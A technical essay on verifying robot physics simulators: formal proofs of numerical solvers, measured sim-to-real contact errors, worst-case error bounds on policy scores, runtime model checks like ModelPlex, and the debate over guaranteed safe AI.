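A robot simulator mostly solves ordinary differential equations, in which quantities change with time alone. In *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, Fabian Immler (2018) used Isabelle to prove the correctness of a solver for such equations. The solver uses Runge-Kutta steps and arithmetic on ranges of values to compute a region that must contain the exact solution. Immler used it to check the computations behind Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz equations, a much simplified model of atmospheric convection, behave chaotically.

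For a chaotic system, a region of possible states shows the uncertainty in the result, because it widens where small differences grow. Contact would make it widen abruptly. If a robot's foot catches an edge in some of those states and misses it in others, the solver has to follow both outcomes, and this happens often when a robot walks.

Ariel Kellison and Andrew Appel (2022) came closer to the code in a typical simulator. In *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, they used Coq to prove the accuracy of a C program that simulates a weight on an ideal spring with the leapfrog method, a close relative of semi-implicit Euler. Their proof covers discretization error, rounding error and the C code. The weight resembles the foot on the springy floor used earlier, but it has no damping and never leaves its spring, so the program doesn't have to detect contact.

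### Proofs about stability and energy formulas

*Shock with Confidence* (Gorard and Hakim, 2025) covers a wider class of equations with weaker theorems. Its system takes a set of equations for waves and shocks, writes a C solver for them and tries to prove properties of that solver, including numerical stability and conservation of quantities that flow between neighboring cells. None of the theorems limits how far the output can be from the exact solution.

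The system proved every property it attempted for three of the four sets of equations, including a form of Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism. Several proofs failed for the fourth set, which describes a gas at constant temperature. Most of these failures were justified. For example, the prover needed the gas density to be positive, and the solver does not guarantee this by itself. In one case, the system failed to prove a conservation property that does hold.

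The C code also depends on unproved steps. The researchers wrote a translator that converts the formulas to C and inserts them into a template. They wrote the prover too, so no small, widely used kernel checks its steps. They describe its rewriting rules as somewhat ad hoc. One rule replaces $\sqrt{x^2}$ with $x$, which is wrong for negative $x$. The error is harmless in their formula for wave speeds, where the root appears with both a plus and a minus sign, but a prover with such a rule can in principle accept false statements.

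In *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs*, Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2025) rely on Lean's reliable kernel to check their proofs, but the proofs don't cover rounding. Their Lean program, LeanLJ, computes the energy between particles in a box where a particle that leaves on one side re-enters on the other. They list a missing minus sign among the errors Lean can help catch before a program runs. For example, they proved that the fast energy formula equals the textbook one, and Lean would reject that proof if a programmer reversed a sign in the fast version.

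These theorems are about exact real numbers, but the program runs on rounded ones. The researchers wrote each function to accept either kind of number, so the proofs and the program share one definition. However, the theorems do not bound the rounding error.

One of LeanLJ's theorems also partly addresses the dropped-pair problem. It proves that the list of particle pairs has $N(N-1)/2$ entries for $N$ particles. However, a list can have the correct length and still omit a pair. For three particles, a list with (0,1) twice and (1,2) once has the correct three entries but omits (0,2). Ruling this out would require a theorem that every pair appears exactly once.

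### Contact

None of these programs computes forces between bodies that meet and separate, which is the part of a robot simulator that most needs proof. For a related problem in aviation, Anthony Narkawicz and César Muñoz at NASA produced machine-checked proofs of algorithms that detect whether two aircraft will come too close to each other. Such algorithms treat the space around an aircraft as a simple shape, whereas a robot's gripper may consist of dozens of irregular pieces. It is unclear whether anyone has proved correct a complete collision detector or contact solver of the kind robot simulators use.

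A correctness theorem for a contact solver needs an exact solution to compare the solver's output with, and the ordinary contact laws may give several solutions or none. MuJoCo's convex approximation makes such a theorem easier to state, but a solver proved correct for it would still leave the gap that the approximation creates under sliding bodies.

An easier option is to prove only the checker that tests the solver's output, not the solver itself. Fountoulakis and colleagues trace the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1948 bounded the error of a computed matrix inverse by multiplying the inverse by the original matrix and measuring how far the product was from the identity.

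The same idea works for the PhysX distance routine that threw the can out of its basket. Suppose the routine reports that $p$ and $q$ are the nearest points of two convex pieces. Let $n$ be the direction from $p$ to $q$, let $a$ run over the corners of the first piece and $b$ over the corners of the second. Then

$$\min_b\,(n\cdot b) - \max_a\,(n\cdot a) \;\le\; \text{true distance} \;\le\; |q - p|.$$

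The right-hand inequality holds because $p$ and $q$ belong to the pieces. The left-hand inequality holds because no two points can be closer than their separation along $n$. If the two bounds agree to within a tolerance, the reported distance is correct to within that tolerance. In the episode with the can, the routine reported 26.95 millimeters for pieces 21.1 millimeters apart. The lower bound cannot exceed 21.1, so the bounds would have differed by at least 5.85 millimeters and the check would have failed.

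This check takes one pass over the corners, and the proof that it is correct is short except for the part about rounding. The check also has to confirm that $p$ and $q$ lie on their pieces. The distance routine can contain any error, as long as the simulator has a slower, reliable method to use when the check fails.

### How little the formal libraries hold

Proofs take less work when they can build on earlier ones. Boldo and colleagues found this when they had to develop basic results about approximation themselves. In late 2026, Fountoulakis and colleagues searched the main proof collections for material on numerical methods.

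| Collection | Size | On numerical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, the main Lean library | About 182,000 theorems and lemmas | 13 |
| Archive of Formal Proofs, for Isabelle | 1,040 entries | 12 |
| Released Coq and Rocq packages | 593 packages | 19 |
| Four widely used Lean benchmarks | 7,091 problems | 1 |

The thirteen results in Mathlib are in two files, one about an experimental model of rounded arithmetic and the other about a simple rule for approximating integrals. The single benchmark problem involves three steps of an optimization method in exact arithmetic. The Isabelle archive had no entry on how rounding errors build up in matrix calculations, and a proof about a contact solver would probably need one.

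The researchers searched by keyword and read each hit, so they may have missed work listed under other names. A collision detector, for example, might well be listed under geometry. But even if there were several times as many results, the libraries would still contain little simulation code.

AI systems may fill this gap quickly. Fountoulakis and colleagues used AI agents to build a Lean library with 48,122 lines that begin a theorem or lemma. It includes selected material from every chapter of a standard textbook on rounding error. They then gave a coding agent 60 statements from research papers and had it prove each one three times with access to the library and three times without. Lean accepted all 360 proofs. Access cut the average time by 62% when the library held at least two substantial results that a proof could use, and increased it by 3% when the library held none.

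This suggests that the effort Boldo and colleagues needed is falling, though the 60 statements were mathematical theorems, not claims about existing programs. The library's error bounds assume that no calculation overflows or underflows, and connecting them to compiled code is still future work.

### What a proof takes on trust

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more, because the kernel does not check whether a definition is the intended one. Krippendorf and colleagues report that AI systems are weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs. LeanLJ uses one function for both positions and differences between positions, and Lean accepted this because both are real numbers. The researchers were somewhat dissatisfied with this choice, although the results were valid.

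One way to catch an incorrect definition is to prove additional facts about it, which Krippendorf and colleagues compare to unit tests, the small tests programmers write for individual functions. For a damper, such facts might be that the force opposes the motion, doubles when the speed doubles, and is zero at rest. A definition with the wrong sign fails the first of these. Fountoulakis and colleagues have separate agents check whether the formal statement implies the original claim and vice versa, but they acknowledge that separate reviewers can make the same mistake.

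Writing a precise specification can also expose errors by itself. Krippendorf and colleagues mention that formalizing a stability condition from a widely cited 2006 physics paper revealed that it missed edge cases. Optimizers search for edge cases, so stating a rule for every case is useful to a simulator team even if it never finishes the proof.

A simulation's result depends on the compiler and the hardware as well as the source code. A compiler that reorders additions can change the answer, because rounded addition depends on the order. Gorard and Hakim give the example of $(10^{30} - 10^{30}) + 1$, which gives 1, while $10^{30} + (-10^{30} + 1)$ gives 0. A team can remove much of this risk by using verified compilers and verified processor arithmetic. That is harder when training on graphics processors because, as Fountoulakis and colleagues point out, manufacturers do not always publish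 how their specialized units round.

The code around the proved part is probably the larger risk. LeanLJ's first file reader failed to load all the atoms, so the program computed wrong energies even though its energy functions were proved correct. Tests caught the error. Proving the physics engine correct would not have prevented the mjlab fault in joint friction.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that coordinate several computers and have machine-checked proofs. Code review and testing found 16 bugs, some serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified and unverified code met, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

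The study supports proof and testing about equally. The proved parts held up, and the researchers knew to look for the remaining errors at the boundaries between proved and unproved code. Simulators have many such boundaries, including scene files, robot descriptions, motor settings and reward code. Developers who prove their collision code correct should therefore test the code that supplies its inputs at least as thoroughly as before.

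A proof applies only to inputs that meet its assumptions. If a theorem covers joint speeds up to 50 radians per second, it guarantees nothing about a policy that reaches 60. In ordinary software such inputs are accidents, but an optimizer may seek them out if they raise the score. A program can check the assumptions at every step and end the episode when one fails, so the simulation doesn't continue where the proof no longer applies.

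### A proved floor that still gives way

Suppose a team proves that its simulation of the springy floor used earlier, with a stiffness $k$ of 10,000 newtons per meter and a damping $c$ of 40, computes a depth within 0.1 millimeters of the exact solution for every push up to 1,000 newtons. This theorem guarantees that the program computes the 50 millimeters this floor gives under 500 newtons to within 0.1 millimeters. A program that stopped the foot at 10 millimeters would violate the theorem, even though a firmer real floor might stop it there.

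The team could instead try to prove that the foot never sinks more than 10 millimeters, assuming that the push stays below 100 newtons. Under a steady push $P$ the depth is $P/k$, here at most 10 millimeters, so this looks safe. But the proof fails, because a sudden push makes the foot overshoot. A 1-kilogram foot that starts at rest on the surface reaches

$$x_{\max} = \frac{P}{k}\left(1 + e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right), \qquad \zeta = \frac{c}{2\sqrt{km}} = 0.2,$$

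which is 15 millimeters for a push of 100 newtons.

Ending the episode when the contact force $kx + c\dot{x}$ exceeds 100 newtons, as suggested earlier, does limit how deep the foot can go. The foot gets deeper only while it moves down. During that motion $\dot{x}$ is positive and the damper adds to the spring's force, so $kx$ is at most 100 newtons and the depth at most 10 millimeters.

The program checks the force only once per step, so the theorem must also allow for the distance the foot travels between checks, which is 2 millimeters at 1 meter per second with 2-millisecond steps. An optimizer could still use 12 millimeters to slip a body under a bar.

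## Whether the remaining model error can be measured and bounded

A theorem can guarantee that a simulated foot sinks no more than 12 millimeters into the floor, but finding out how far a real foot sinks requires a physical measurement. Researchers measure this kind of model error by recording a real motion and comparing it with a simulation run from the same starting state.

### Tossed cubes and a jumping robot

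In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three physics engines with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimeter acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They entered the cube's measured size and mass, then used a search program to choose the friction, stiffness and damping that brought each engine's trajectories closest to the real ones.

| Engine | Average position error | Average rotation error | Fitted friction coefficient |
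|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 mm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 mm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 mm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

These errors are mostly model error, because shorter time steps did not reduce them. The researchers fitted and scored the engines on the same tosses, but this probably made little difference to the scores because each engine had only three adjustable numbers.

A tilt test on the real table gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, which none of the fitted values matches. The fitted friction seems to have compensated for other simplifications in the model, as the damping of −40 did in the earlier example. *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues, 2017) fitted six common contact models to recorded impacts and also found the resulting parameters hard to interpret physically. A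 value fitted to tossed cubes may therefore be wrong for a robot's foot.

Some tosses were also much worse than the averages suggest. The rotation errors have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, which is as large as the average. The real cube bounced a little, but the cube in Drake and Bullet bounced less. Occasionally the simulated cube slid along the table while the real one hopped and came to rest on a different face. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but its impacts were softer and it sank deeper into the table. All three engines simulated certain tosses poorly, often ones in which an edge or corner scraped the table. Acosta and colleagues found no property that clearly separated these tosses from the rest, so they could not give users a list of motions to avoid.

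They also recorded 22 landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot, and replayed the measured motor torques in Drake and MuJoCo. Both engines closely reproduced the pelvis's vertical speed over the 50 milliseconds around each impact. The errors were largest when Cassie landed on the rear of its feet, because the simulated robot twisted more than the real one. This is probably because both engines apply contact forces at single points, which can't resist twisting, whereas a real rubber pad touches the ground over an area. Acosta and colleagues concluded that simulators are suitable for designing controllers with impacts. That seems fair for a controller that lands normally, but an optimizer rewarded for turning quickly might converge on heel landings.

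### Sliding and bouncing in 2026

*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The team recorded about 1,560 real trials with motion-capture cameras and simulated 14 of their 22 kinds of task in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. They measured friction, bounciness and stiffness separately and left all other settings at their defaults. To make the tasks comparable, they divided each engine's error by the typical difference between one real trial and the average of the real trials. A value below 1 means the engine came closer to the average than a real trial typically does.

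| Task | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Satin cloth flung through the air | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Soft foam under shear | 26.13 | 15.26 | 26.57 |

None of the three engines, Isaac Sim, Newton and Genesis, was best throughout. They often predicted sliding as accurately as a repeated experiment would, but all three predicted bouncing poorly. In Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls, Isaac Sim passed on only about a fifth as much momentum as the real balls did, and Newton about a quarter. A simulated pendulum that should have kept its energy lost 3.4% in Isaac Sim and 2.2% in Newton, but gained 4.1% in Genesis, an error more useful to an optimizer than a loss.

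Some of this error may come from the time step rather than the model. The rigid-body scenes ran at 180 steps per second, so a ball falling at 2 meters per second moves 11 millimeters between steps. Fitting the contact parameters would probably also help. In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026), fitting MuJoCo's contact parameters to a few real trajectories cut the average error on test trajectories from 1.14 to 0.73, though the simulation still didn't fully match the real data.

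A model that matches reality better can greatly improve how well policies transfer. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight of ten policies trained with the best-matching model transferred to a real grasp, and none trained with the worst-matching model did. The survey's standard for an adequate simulator is that the errors critical to the task stay within what the policy can tolerate, and that paired tests on a real robot confirm it. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) includes 22 such paired evaluations. Its object replays also leave every object free to slip, because a simulator that glues a grasped object to the gripper would hide the error being measured.

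### Which simplification causes which error

A measurement on a real cube gives the total error but not its source. *Contact Models in Robotics* separates the sources by running several contact models in one program and comparing their results with an exact or very finely computed solution of the ideal contact laws.

| Contact model | Engines that use it | What it gives up | Effect on a sliding cube |
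|---|---|---|---|
| Friction limit shaped like a pyramid | Bullet, PhysX, ODE, DART | Equal friction in all directions | Drifts sideways |
| Convex relaxation | MuJoCo, Drake's convex solver | No push without touching | Glides and bounces |
| RaiSim's model | RaiSim | Friction directly opposite to the motion | Loses too little energy |
| Full contact laws | Research solvers | Nothing | Matches the exact energy |

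Solvers for the full laws have weaker guarantees of finding an answer. When a 1,000-kilogram cube rested on a 1-gram cube, every solver that handled one contact at a time failed, including the one for the full laws.

The comparison also bears on the claim by MuJoCo's developers that soft contact adds realism. *Contact Models in Robotics* treats MuJoCo's default softness as a numerical trick without a physical purpose, partly because it also weakens friction: a standing robot pushed sideways oscillates slightly instead of staying still. If the softness described a material, it could be measured and its uncertainty stated, but a value chosen to help the solver can only be fitted. However, the reference solution also simplifies by assuming perfectly rigid bodies, so a model that matches it may still differ from contact with a real floor.

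### What a bound on the error would buy

These studies report errors in motion, mostly as averages. A team that trains a policy needs to know how wrong the score can be. Suppose that the simulated score $J_{\text{code}}$ and the real score $J_{\text{real}}$ differ by at most $d$ for every policy the optimizer can choose. With $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ again standing for the policies that score highest in simulation and in reality,

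$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{code}}(\hat\pi) - d \;\ge\; J_{\text{code}}(\pi^*) - d \;\ge\; J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - 2d.$$

The outer steps apply the bound, once to each policy. The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ performs at least as well in simulation as the best real policy does. The policy chosen in simulation therefore performs at most $2d$ worse in reality than the best real policy.

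The loss can be as large as the bound. Suppose $d$ is half a meter, and one policy actually covers 10 meters while another covers 9. If the simulator gives both a score of 9.5, the optimizer may pick the worse one and lose a meter. The exploitability theorem described earlier shows that such reversals almost always exist, and the bound limits the loss they can cause.

Bounds can also show that a comparison is inconclusive. Zhou and colleagues computed a range for each policy's success rate on the five container tasks where PhysX sometimes threw objects. They counted every episode with such a throw as a failure for the lower end and as a success for the upper end. LingBot-VA's range was 75.8% to 98.5% and HyVLA's was 86.0% to 96.0%. The ranges overlap, so they don't show which policy is better, although HyVLA's reported rate was higher, at 90.0% compared with 83.1%. A ranking can still be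 right when the bounds are too wide to prove it. Across five models, the ranking in the repaired engine followed the ranking on a real robot.

### Why the bound has to cover every policy

Suppose a simulator predicts how far a robot will travel to within half a meter for 999 of 1,000 policies. Under the last policy, the robot travels 40 meters in simulation by launching itself off a badly modeled contact, and in reality it falls over at once. The average error is still only about half a meter, but the optimizer will choose that policy.

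Errors for individual policies can be very large. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained policies to balance a pole in one engine and tested them in another, with 100 random seeds per combination. With one algorithm, policies trained in Bullet averaged 175 points out of 200 there and 6 in MuJoCo. These averages differ by 169 points, so whatever a real pole would do, at least one engine's average for these policies must be wrong by 84 points or more. The two versions of the task may differ in more than their physics, so this figure probably overstates the contact and integration errors. Either way, testing only in Bullet would not have revealed the gap.

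Agreement with recorded data doesn't bound the remaining error, because a policy may visit states that the data rarely or never include. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) measures this mismatch with a coverage constant $\kappa$, the largest ratio between how often any available policy visits a situation and how often the data contain it. If heel landings make up one in 10,000 recorded steps and a policy spends half its time in them, $\kappa$ is at least 5,000. A simulator with an average error of 0.01 millimeters per step on the data could then have an average error of 50 millimeters per step for that policy. If the data contain no heel landings, this method gives no bound. The learned walking simulator described earlier is an example of the problem. Further training improved its predictions but usually led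 to policies that couldn't walk.

Even a small error at every step does not always give a useful bound on the score. Dann and colleagues' analysis implies

$$|J_{\text{code}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \;\le\; \gamma L \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} w_t.$$

Here $w_t$ is the average distance between the simulated and the real next state at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later steps count less, and $L$ is the most the score can change per meter of displacement. Suppose a robot earns up to one point per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, which makes the maximum score 100 points. If each simulated step is off by at most 0.1 millimeters, the sum is at most 0.01 meters. On open ground, where a meter of displacement changes the score by perhaps 50 points, the score is off by at most half a point. At the edge of a platform, one millimeter can determine whether the robot falls and loses all 100 points,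 so $L$ is 100,000 points per meter. The bound is then 990 points, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum score.

### A model wide enough to contain the measurements

A model can allow for error by predicting a set of outcomes instead of just one. In 2016 Hendrik Roehm, Matthias Althoff and colleagues described a test for such models called reachset conformance. For each starting state and sequence of commands, the tester computes every state the model allows at each moment and checks that the real system's measured states are among them. If the real system always stays inside the set, it cannot hit an obstacle that the set never touches.

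For example, a wheeled robot might drive toward a wall at 2 meters per second and get a command to brake when it is 1 meter away. In the simulator, the brakes act at once and slow the robot at 4 meters per second squared. In tests on the real robot, the braking varies between 3.2 and 4.3 meters per second squared and begins 20 to 50 milliseconds late. The team therefore uses a model that allows any braking from 3 to 4.5 meters per second squared and any delay up to 60 milliseconds. The table gives the distance to the wall.

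| Time after the command | Simulator | Weakest real test | Wider model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.68 m | 0.64 m | 0.63 to 0.69 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.52 m | 0.40 m | 0.37 to 0.56 m |
| After stopping | 0.50 m | 0.28 m | 0.21 to 0.56 m |

The simulator is wrong by more than 20 centimeters in the weakest test, but the wider model contains that test at every moment. It allows a stopping distance of at most

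$$2 \times 0.06 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 0.79 \text{ m},$$

so a robot that starts braking at least 0.79 meters from the wall never hits it, as long as the real brakes stay within the model's limits. An optimizer that trains in the original simulator and gets a reward for speed would learn to brake at 0.50 meters. With the weakest brakes from the tests, the robot would then hit the wall at 1.2 meters per second.

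Training with the wider model removes the optimizer's reason to exploit the simulator. Give each policy the worst score that any allowed outcome produces, and call it $J_{\text{worst}}$. If the model allows what the real system does, the real score is at least as high, and the policy chosen this way satisfies

$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{worst}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{worst}}(\pi^*).$$

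The simulator can no longer overstate a policy's performance. The loss compared with the best real policy is at most $J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{worst}}(\pi^*)$, and this bound grows as the set gets wider. For a score that depends on the whole motion, the model has to allow each complete real path, which is stricter than containing the real position at each moment.

Unlike domain randomization, the set can also cover unmodeled physics. For example, a team that doesn't understand why the robot sometimes drifts can allow for a push of up to 5 newtons in any direction.

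Tests can refute conformance but cannot prove it. A hundred stops on dry concrete are weak evidence about stops on a wet ramp, and a new policy may brake while turning, which nobody tested. The set may also become too wide to be useful, so the method suits braking much better than bouncing. For the tossed cube, the set would have to contain the tosses that ended on a different face, so it would allow several resting faces after an edge impact.

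### Checking the model while the robot runs

Since no test covers every floor, the robot can also check its model during use. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex, a method for doing this, in 2014. An engineer first proves that a controller is safe for a particular model. ModelPlex then uses a proof to derive a formula that compares the previous measurement with the current one and is true only if the model allows the change. The robot evaluates the formula in every control cycle. The proof applies to the motion so far as long as the formula has stayed true, and the robot switches to a fallback action, such as an emergency stop, when it becomes false.

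With the brakes fully engaged, the braking robot's speed must fall by 0.15 to 0.225 meters per second in each 50-millisecond control cycle. If the robot reaches a dusty patch and its speed falls by only 0.10, its braking is 2 meters per second squared, below the model's minimum of 3, and the check fails within one cycle.

By then it may be too late, because at that rate the robot needs at least a meter to stop, and it began braking 0.79 meters from the wall. The usual fallback is to brake, but here the brakes are the problem, so the robot needs a separate emergency brake, or it could make a brief test stop before it gets close. ModelPlex also checks each command before the robot carries it out. This is useful for a trained policy because if a proved check can reject the neural network's commands, nobody needs to prove anything about the network itself.

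These checks protect the deployed robot but don't improve the simulator. A policy that learned to exploit a simulation error will trigger the fallback, so the robot stops safely without doing its job. The checks also need accurate measurements, because an error of a few centimeters per second in the measured speed can cause a false alarm or hide a real problem.

### Training the simulator against its worst case

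Dann and colleagues try to reduce the largest error directly. They treat simulator learning as a game in which one player chooses the policy whose real and simulated scores differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. In the notation used here, the aim is

$$\min_{\text{simulator}}\; \max_{\pi}\; |J_{\text{code}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|,$$

which is the smallest $d$ that any available simulator can achieve.

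Trying every policy is impossible, so they prove that the largest difference is at most a constant times the score of another reinforcement-learning problem. In that problem, an agent acts in the real system and earns a reward equal to the simulator's error at each step, so it learns to go where the simulator is most wrong. They retrain the simulator on the data the agent collects there, then repeat the process.

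In the simplest example, an agent must cross a plane through a gap in a wall while wind pushes it downward near the gap. Data from random movement contained few visits to the gap, and the simulator predicted the wind badly. The error-seeking procedure concentrated on that region, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

They then gave each method a million steps in four standard control tasks and trained a new policy entirely inside the resulting simulator. With error-seeking data, the new policies came close to the best possible real score in all four tasks. With data from an agent that pursued only the task reward, they failed in three. In a separate comparison on five tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the sensitive regions, such as contacts and joint limits, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. For the pendulum, overall error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while error in the sensitive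 regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. A simulator of limited size has to give up some accuracy in harmless states to gain it in states an optimizer would exploit.

The "real" system in all these tasks was itself a simulation, so damage was not a concern. On a physical robot that makes 50 decisions per second, a million steps would take about five and a half hours, which is practical. The bigger problem is that the error-seeking agent would look for violent impacts and joint limits, which can break the robot. The procedure also doesn't certify a value of $d$. If the agent finds an error of 5 points, the largest error is at least 5, but a better search might find 20. The theorem requires the best possible error-seeking agent, and training doesn't guarantee finding it.

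### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed using the same structure for AI systems in general. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee is meant to be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, so the world model has to include its own uncertainty.

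Andrew Dickson objected the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will get strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world. At best, he expected guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He argued that the dangers people worry about most involve systems too complex to model, such as the human body's reaction to a new virus, and that nobody has the detailed measurements needed to start such a model. He also doubted that advances in AI would supply the missing models in time.

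The braking robot is a partial answer to this objection. The team never modeled the surface of the brake pads. It needed only a range that contains the pads' effect, and a few dozen stops can suggest one. Dalrymple and colleagues also don't require a model that is accurate in every detail, because a model can allow for what its makers don't know, including uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. Dickson's demand for precise measurements is therefore too strong for tasks where a rough range is enough.

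His objection is much stronger where the range would have to include nearly every outcome. No one can state a useful range for the effects of an arbitrary new virus, and a model that allowed for every possible effect could not be used to certify any experiment with one as safe. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what share of important tasks are like braking rather than like the virus.

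The 2026 measurements support a mixed answer even for ordinary objects. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best engines reproduced sliding as closely as a repeated experiment did, but no engine came within a factor of 15 of that standard for a bouncing ball. Dann and colleagues' work strengthens the case for guaranteed safe AI by giving modelers a way to search for the largest error. Their work also supports Dickson's argument, because their guarantee does not hold where the data omit states that an adversarial policy would visit, and an AI system in an open environment has far more such states than a pendulum does.

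### What wider bounds cost

A wider model is more likely to contain the truth, but it proves fewer actions safe. Suppose the wheeled robot drives through a warehouse aisle where a person may step out half a meter ahead. It may drive only as fast as it can certainly stop within that distance. With a delay of up to 60 milliseconds and braking of at least $a$, the speed $v$ has to satisfy

$$0.06\,v + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le 0.5.$$

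| What the model allows | Highest speed it can prove safe |
|---|---|
| Braking of exactly 4 m/s², no delay | 2.0 m/s |
| Braking of at least 3 m/s² | 1.56 m/s |
| Braking of at least 2.5 m/s² | 1.44 m/s |
| Braking of at least 1 m/s², as on a wet floor | 0.94 m/s |
| No lower limit on braking | 0 m/s |

Replacing the exact model with the range of models that fit the tests reduces the robot's speed by about a fifth. Allowing for a wet floor cuts speed by more than half, even when the floor is dry. If the team rules nothing out, it can prove the robot safe only if the robot stands still.

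Wide bounds can also make a task impossible. A robot that approaches a shelf at 2 meters per second has to start braking 0.79 meters away if the weakest braking the model allows is 3 meters per second squared, and 0.92 meters away if it is 2.5. With typical brakes the robot stops in about 0.56 meters, which leaves it 23 centimeters from the shelf under the narrower bound and 36 under the wider one. If its arm reaches 30 centimeters, it can't pick anything up under the wider bound. Approaching at 1 meter per second solves this, because the robot then stops about 10 centimeters away even under the wider bound, but each approach takes longer.

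More measurement can recover some of the lost speed. A robot that makes a short test stop on each new floor can use the narrow range for dry concrete and keep the wide one for wet ramps. A runtime check covers floors that change after the test, if the fallback still works when the check fails.
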